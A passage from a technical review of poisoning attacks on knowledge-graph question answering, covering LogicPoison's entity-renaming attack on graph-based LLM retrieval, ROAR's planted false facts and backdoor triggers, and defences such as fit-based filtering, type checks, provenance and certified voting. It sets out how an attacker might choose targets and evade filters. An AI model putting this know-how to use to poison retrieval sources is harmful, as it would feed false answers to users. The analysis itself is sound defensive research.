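Attacks limited to seven deletions changed PageRank by about 0.002, betweenness by about 0.0003 and eigenvector centrality by about 0.053, but they changed the answers to a third of the questions on DBpedia. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that such attacks could escape standard checks of a graph's integrity.

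These small changes are weak evidence about how much damage an edit at the answer does, though. DBpedia has about 1.3 billion triples, so seven deletions would barely move a graph-wide average wherever they fell. The paper also does not state which entities the figures cover or whether they are relative changes. Average PageRank in a graph of 6.6 million entities is about 0.00000015, so an absolute change of 0.002 in one entity's score would be about 13,000 times the average score.

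More basically, global centrality is a weak guide to damage because it ignores relation names, whereas a query follows particular relations in a particular order. Suppose one piece of malware has 1,000 links, but only two products lead to it by target-by and it leads to only one mitigation. It carries 2 × 1 = 2 routes for the question "What mitigates the malware that targets this product?" Another has 40 links, 20 from products and 20 to mitigations, so it carries 20 × 20 = 400. Degree, the number of links, ranks the first far higher, although the second carries 200 times as many routes for this type of question.

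How an added edge next to the answer would compare with one next to the anchor is unknown for embedding systems.

### At a hub

Network theory gives a reason to expect hubs to be weak points. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LogicPoison*, draw on it to attack systems that build a graph from documents and let a language model answer from it. In many large networks a few entities have a great many links and most have few. Such a network survives random losses well but can fall apart when someone removes its hubs. Whether it holds together depends on the ratio

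κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

where k is an entity's number of links and the angle brackets mean an average over all entities. Suppose 999 entities have two links each and one hub has 200. Then κ is about 20. Removing the hub also takes one link from each of 200 other entities, and κ falls to about 1.9.

This theory counts removed entities, whereas a poisoning budget counts triples. Removing that hub would take 200 deletions, one for each of its links, which is twice ROAR's default budget.

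When a system answers queries by looking up edges, hubs are good places to add a false edge because of their high fan-out. In an embedding system, however, a hub's many true facts limit how far one false fact can move its vector. If the vector is a simple average over an entity's facts, one false fact moves an entity with 9 true facts a tenth of the way to the attacker's target, and an entity with 999 only a thousandth of the way. If a query's top answer changes only after a shift of 5%, the false fact changes the top answer to every query through the first entity and to none through the hub. A hub may still be useful to the attacker as the other end of the edge, since linking a sparsely connected entity to a hub mainly moves the sparsely connected entity.

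LogicPoison seems to compare hubs directly with query-specific entities, which Xiao and colleagues call bridges. The attack swaps names in the source documents. Its global half targets the 5% of entities of each type, such as people or places, that appear in the most documents. Its query-specific half targets the entities that a language model lists as important to each question. The attack then shifts the names within each type by one position so that, for example, every mention of one city becomes a mention of another.

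Xiao and colleagues tested the two halves of the attack separately and together on the 2WikiMultihopQA benchmark, with three language models and two graph-based systems. Each half worked alone, but the combination worked best. They recommend the global half to an attacker who knows little about the questions, because it needs no language model and took about 2 minutes, compared with 21 for the other half. In a separate test on a retrieval system without a graph, swapping more than the top 5% of entities brought little further gain.

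The ablation does not show which position is more vulnerable, because the two halves change different numbers of entities. The labels are also misleading, because most of the "bridges" that the attack keeps are probably names in the question, which makes them anchors. The prompt restricts the language model to the wording of the question, and the attack then drops anything that the documents do not contain as a named entity. This step would usually remove a description such as "the country where the operatives originated".

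The swap also does not break the graph apart. If every mention of an entity changes in the same way, the extracted graph keeps its shape and only the labels change, apart from errors caused by partial names. Every entity keeps its number of links, and both κ and the graph's largest eigenvalue stay the same. Xiao and colleagues use that eigenvalue to argue that hubs dominate the flow of information.

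If the attack swaps Mirai and Brickerbot everywhere, the chain from BusyBox and DDoS passes through an entity labelled Brickerbot but still ends at "credential reset". Swapping BusyBox with another tool changes the answer, because the question then starts from the wrong entity. In principle, then, the attack does damage when it renames an entity in the question or the answer, but not when it renames an intermediate one.

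The results suggest that damage to the graph's structure was not the main cause of the wrong answers. If it had been, a plain retrieval system with no graph should have done better than Microsoft's GraphRAG. But with GPT-4o-mini, both systems answered 92% of the attacked HotpotQA questions wrongly, according to a language model that judged the answers. These rates include questions the systems would have got wrong anyway.

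The results of LogicPoison and the false-chain attack are weak evidence of how false edges affect Query2Box or GQE. A language model receives only the triples or passages that the system retrieves, so a false edge has to lie near the question to matter. Embedding models train on every triple, including those far from any given query. A language model can also reject a retrieved fact that conflicts with what it learned in training, as may have happened with Portuguese and Dutch. An embedding model trained on perfectly renamed data would learn equally good vectors with the wrong labels, so renaming doesn't measure how far an added edge moves the vectors. False chains are more likely to work against QTO and FIT, which give stored edges full confidence, but no one has tested this.

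### How attacks on embeddings choose influential triples

Another way to find weak points is to identify the existing triples a trained model depends on most. Recent attacks on link prediction do this for the whole graph, without targeting a particular question.

The attack in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* learns logical if-then rules from the graph and then changes triples so that the rules hold less often, according to Memariani, Sharma and colleagues in *When Confidence Turns Against You*. One such rule might be "if A is a variant of B, and M mitigates B, then M mitigates A". A triple that says what mitigates a malware family with 50 variants supports 50 uses of this rule, while the same kind of triple for malware without variants supports none. Influence in this sense depends on the relations around a triple, as it does for a query, and not on the number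 of links alone.

Memariani and colleagues instead trained a link predictor, used it to score every training triple for plausibility, and sorted the triples into ten equal groups from least to most plausible. They then corrupted triples from one group at a time by replacing the head, relation or tail at random, and retrained the model. Each run corrupted 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples. The study covered eight link predictors and five graphs, with six random seeds for each setting.

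On the three denser graphs, the most damaging triples usually had medium to high scores, though the highest-scoring group often did less damage than the groups just below it. On the two sparser graphs, triples with low to medium scores did more damage, though this pattern was less consistent between models. For the model TransH on KINSHIP, a small graph of family ties, corrupting 2% of the triples lowered MRR by 10.5% when they came from the most damaging group and by 3.2% when they were chosen at random.

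That comparison is biased in the method's favor because it sets the best of ten groups against a single random selection. Even if the scores were uninformative, the largest of ten noisy results would usually beat one typical result. The regular pattern on the dense graphs is better evidence that the scores help. Memariani and colleagues did not compare their method with the rule-based attack, whose code was not public, so it is unclear which finds more influential triples.

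They attribute the pattern to redundancy. A triple between two frequently mentioned entities can be highly plausible but have little influence, because many other facts constrain the same vectors. A triple about a rare entity may score low on plausibility but be one of the few facts the model has about that entity. The same redundancy should make the vectors of hubs hard to move, and it implies that influence per triple falls as degree rises.

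The study did not test the effect of degree directly, and comparing its graphs shows no clear trend. Averaged over the eight models, randomly corrupting 6% of the triples lowered MRR by about 14% on both UMLS, a medical graph with 48 triples per entity, and WN18RR, which has about two. MRR fell by 6% to 7% on FB15k-237, with 21 triples per entity, and on NELL-995-h100, with fewer than three. The graphs differ in many other ways, so a proper test would corrupt equal numbers of triples around rare and common entities within one graph. It would also need multi-hop queries, since all these results concern single links.

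### The best position for each goal

The best place for a false edge is generally an entity that the attacker's target queries share and other queries do not. Suppose, for the three-hop question about publishers, that Mirai targets 10 products and that a credential reset mitigates malware that targets 200. An edge next to BusyBox changes the answer for one product, an edge at Mirai for 10, and an edge at "credential reset" for 200. If the attacker cares only about BusyBox, it makes up 100%, 10% and 0.5% of the affected products, respectively.

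For a single query on a lookup system, a false edge often does most damage at the end of the chain, because an edge there bypasses every branch. For query embeddings, the neighbourhood of the anchor is the only position with experimental support.

To change the answers to many queries, an attacker needs to target something the queries share. ROAR's backdoor attack is a special case in which all the target queries share an anchor. If they instead share a relation between two entities further along, that link is the natural target, and Liang and colleagues built their attack on language-model systems around such links. In a lookup, the best choice is an entity with many paths in and out along the relations that the queries use. In an embedding system, the best targets are probably entities with enough links to affect several queries but too few to keep a false edge from moving their vectors.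 This prediction follows from the averaging model and has not been tested.

An attack is more likely to be noticed if it changes entities that many other users ask about, such as hubs and popular answers. Targeting an obscure anchor affects fewer other questions, but a large batch of new facts is conspicuous there. Spreading the facts over neighbouring entities hides them better but weakens their influence on the anchor and causes more side effects. The ROAR experiments do not vary how widely the facts are spread, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

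## Filtering false facts and training against attacks

Xi and colleagues tested two defences against ROAR. Removing suspicious facts from the graph weakened the attack but also made answers to ordinary questions worse. Training the system on questions that contain misleading conditions does nothing against an attacker who only plants facts in the graph.

### Removing the facts that fit worst

The filter is based on the assumption that artificial facts fit poorly with neighbouring facts. It scores every fact with the fit formula from ROAR's search and removes the m% with the worst fit. The table gives HIT@5 on questions without the trigger, which shows how much the filter worsens answers for ordinary users.

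| Facts removed | Vulnerability | Diagnosis | Freebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

When Xi and colleagues raised the share of removed facts from 10% to 30%, the wrong answer's HIT@5 on vulnerability questions fell by 0.23 for the version of ROAR that only plants facts. The extra filtering also lowered HIT@5 on ordinary vulnerability questions by 0.21, so it harmed normal performance almost as much as it weakened the attack. Filtering had less effect on the combined attack because its misleading conditions make up for some of the lost facts.

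The filter deletes mostly genuine facts because false ones are rare. The cyber-threat graph has about 996,000 facts, and ROAR adds at most 100. Removing 10% deletes about 99,600 facts, so even if all 100 false ones are among them, about 999 of every 1,000 deleted facts are genuine.

The paper does not report how many false facts the filter caught. It also does not compare the filter with random deletion, and deleting 30% of the facts at random would already remove about 30 of the 100 false ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the fit score.

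### Why a successful attack can hide its own facts

The filter deletes the facts that score worst on ROAR's formula, while ROAR plants the facts that score best when the vectors are at its target positions. If retraining then moves the victim's vectors to similar positions, the planted facts will also fit well in the victim's model.

In the earlier one-number example, BusyBox is at 0 and a target-by hop adds 2, so the true fact that BusyBox is targeted by Mirai fits perfectly if Mirai is at 2. If Emotet is at 6.4, the false triple (BusyBox, target-by, Emotet) misses by 4.4. But if retraining moves BusyBox all the way to 4, the false triple misses by only 0.4 and the true one by 4, so the filter would delete the true fact first. Real vectors usually move only part of the way because training also fits them to true facts, which may be why the filter had some effect.

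A defender could instead score new facts with a model trained before they arrived. In the example, the false triple would then still miss by 4.4 and stand out. But a true report about an unusual new piece of malware might stand out just as much. The attacker could also choose false facts that fit both the old and the new positions, although these would probably move the vectors less. Xi and colleagues do not test this variant, or an attacker who knows about the filter. They note that defences elsewhere in machine learning often fail once attackers adapt to them.

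### Training on misleading questions

For the other defence, Xi and colleagues use the combined version of ROAR to add misleading conditions to each training question, but keep the original answer. For example, a question about malware that targets BusyBox and launches permanent denial-of-service attacks might gain the condition "and launches remote code execution attacks", but the correct answer would still be the mitigation for Brickerbot. From many such examples, the model can learn to give less weight to a condition that conflicts with the others.

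This training weakened attacks that force a chosen answer, especially when the training questions had more misleading conditions than the attacker's questions. It helped much less when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. Xi and colleagues explain that such an attacker has more ways to succeed. An attacker who wants a specific answer, such as "credential reset", has to pull the question towards one point, so the training examples can cover many of the likely attempts. An attacker who only wants an error can pull it in any direction, including ones that the training missed.

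The defence cannot counter an attack that only plants facts, because the user's question contains no misleading condition. The planted facts damage the vectors of the anchor and its neighbours, which every question about that anchor uses. They can also corrupt the training, because the system draws its training questions and the answers it treats as correct from the graph.

The paper does not report how this training affects ordinary questions. A model that has learned to discount an unusual condition might also discount a true one, such as the attack type that distinguishes Brickerbot from Mirai.

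To resist planted facts, a model would instead need to tolerate shifted vectors. In *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) train link predictors for this by adding random noise to entity vectors and teaching the model to predict the noise. On FB15k-237, at the higher of two noise levels, their method raised the MRR of the TuckER model from 14.1% to 28.6%. They did not plant triples or test complex queries. Random noise is also an easier test than ROAR, which chooses false facts that push vectors in a direction useful to the attacker.

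### False facts of a plausible type

Many false facts combine things that do not belong together, and a filter can look for these mismatches. In *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compress a graph to a small set of triples, use entity types to rebuild it from that set, and flag any triple missing from the rebuilt graph. For example, they found a triple in NELL-995 in which a news corporation controls a city called Murdoch, apparently a confusion with the businessman Rupert Murdoch.

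Checking entity types is an effective way to catch random errors. In NELL-995, only 0.13% of the possible combinations of head type, relation and tail type occur, so a random combination is almost certain to look wrong. ROAR, however, plants only facts whose relation already links entities of the same two types, so a filter that checks only the types within each fact would miss all of them. Sun and colleagues' method also uses the types of neighbouring entities, so it might detect some, but they did not test it against an attacker.

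Sun and colleagues looked mainly for errors already present in three standard graphs, but also for abnormal triples that they added. The paper lists 27 triples flagged in NELL-995, but it describes at least 16 of them as correct, including that Idaho borders Oregon and that the Detroit Tigers play baseball. Sun and colleagues also say that the method has trouble telling errors from isolated facts. This is a serious weakness in computer security, where the first report of a new threat may have few links to anything else.

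A language model can check a triple's meaning as well as its types. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use one to score the reliability of every triple, then delete those that score below 0.2. They also merge duplicate entities, such as "LLM" and "large language models". They tested this method on graphs that a language model had extracted from documents, using four question-answering systems and four collections of texts. Another language model compared the answers before and after cleaning, and rated the cleaned graph's answers better overall in 50% to 58% of cases. Merging duplicates contributed more to this result than checking triples.

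Those graphs contained ordinary extraction errors. Zheng and colleagues did not plant false facts or test an attacker who adapts to the check. Such an attacker could run candidate false facts through a similar language model and keep only those that pass. The checking model might reject a claim that a credential reset helps against Brickerbot, which is well documented, but its training data could not cover malware that appeared later.

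In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) instead check the small set of facts that a system selects for a question. A derivability check tests whether an answer follows from these facts, and a consistency check tests whether any of them conflict. For example, if the facts include both that Ann is Mary's parent and that Mary is Ann's sister, the consistency check should flag the contradiction.

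When the researchers added contradictions to facts that had already been selected, the version of the consistency check that needs no handwritten rules caught 83% to 100% of them. The checks did far worse when a false fact was in the graph before selection, as happens in poisoning. When the researchers replaced one relation or entity in a fact that the system needed, the system gave an undetected wrong answer to 97.9% of the affected questions on CLUTRR (a set of invented family stories), 41.1% on PathQuestion and 43.1% on WebQSP. The consistency check flagged only 14 of the 1,132 replacements on WebQSP.

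The cause is that the check usually has nothing to compare the false fact with. It can use evidence from paths only if another chain of facts joins the same two entities. In the selected facts for WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, only 2.5% of the facts between named entities had such a chain. Where one existed, the check also flagged 27.6% of facts that nobody had confirmed as errors.

Jwa and colleagues also tested the check on errors already in the graphs, which they identified by having language models compare facts with Wikidata. The check could not reliably tell these errors from true facts. Like the other two studies, this one did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

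### Requiring several routes or sources

A defender could accept an answer only if several independent routes lead to it. If a lookup system requires k routes that share no triples, an attacker must plant at least k false triples, instead of one, to make a chain query return an answer that no true route supports. For k = 2, this only halves the number of wrong answers that an attacker can add with 100 triples.

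The same rule makes true answers easier to delete. If c independent routes lead to an answer, an attacker normally has to delete c triples to remove it, but under the rule c − k + 1 are enough. With k = 2, the number falls from five to four for an answer with five routes, and from two to one for an answer with two.

It also discards true answers when nobody is attacking. Suppose an answer has two independent two-hop routes in reality, and the graph stores each triple with probability 0.75. Each route is then complete with probability 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. There is about an 81% chance that at least one route is complete, but only a 32% chance that both are.

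Hard answers would all disappear, because by definition they have no complete route of stored triples. A system could also count predicted links, but two predictions may depend on the same false fact and so not be independent evidence.

A system can give poorly supported facts less weight instead of rejecting them. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* describes several methods that score a triple by the other paths between its two entities, or by how well its types and descriptions match. One of these, TransT, multiplies each triple's influence on training by its trust score. The survey treats these methods as defences against noise, but an attacker might be able to exploit them. For example, PTrustE uses only the most trustworthy path it finds, so a single convincing planted path could raise the score of another planted fact.

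Independent sources offer a different kind of redundancy. If the graph records where each fact came from, known as its provenance, the operator can require confirmation from a second source or remove everything from a source later found to be unreliable. Xi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Mitra and others on using provenance against fake reports in cyber-security graphs, but they did not test whether it helps against ROAR.

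Requiring two sources would force an attacker to publish two convincing reports, but would also delay true facts that only one researcher has reported. The requirement works only if the sources are independent, because two news sites that copy the same fabricated report provide no more evidence than one.

### Guarantees for a limited number of false facts

The defences so far can fail against an attack that their designers did not try. A certified defence instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter an answer. Song and colleagues provide such a guarantee for link prediction, using a method from image recognition. They add random noise of size σ to the input many times and estimate a lower bound p on how often the model still gives the right answer. If p is above one half, no shift smaller than

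σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer that wins a vote over noisy copies. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9, the safe distance is about 1.28σ.

In the tests, only about a quarter of the links received any guarantee. The training method hardly changed this share, which stayed at 25.3% for TuckER and rose from 26.3% to 26.6% for another model, HousE.

The guarantee also does not limit the effect of planted facts, because it covers shifts in an entity's vector rather than the number of false triples added. Extending it to planted facts would require proving how far 100 false triples can move the vectors during retraining and accounting for changes to the networks that compute each hop.

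Another approach limits how many votes a false fact can influence. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) presents a certified defence for link prediction that combines predictions from many subgraphs. In the simplest scheme of this kind, a defender divides the triples into 50 separate parts by a fixed rule and trains one model on each. One added triple can then change only one vote. If the right answer wins by 35 votes to 10, adding 12 triples can at most narrow the result to 23 to 22, so the answer is safe against up to 12 additions.

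This scheme suits complex queries badly because it separates the facts that must be combined to answer them. If the division is effectively random, the three triples on a 3p path have a 1 in 2,500 chance of ending up in the same part, so each model would have to predict most of the path.

Overlapping subgraphs keep more paths intact but give each false fact more influence. If every subgraph keeps a random half of the triples, a three-hop path survives in one eighth of the subgraphs, but a false triple appears in half of them and could change half of the votes. For more than half of the subgraphs to contain none of ten false triples, each subgraph could keep at most about 6.7% of the triples. A three-hop path would then survive in only 0.03% of the subgraphs.

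A limited search for certified defences found guarantees for link prediction but none for complex queries. A useful guarantee would have to specify how many false triples an answer can withstand, and cover both how the model is trained and how it combines the links.
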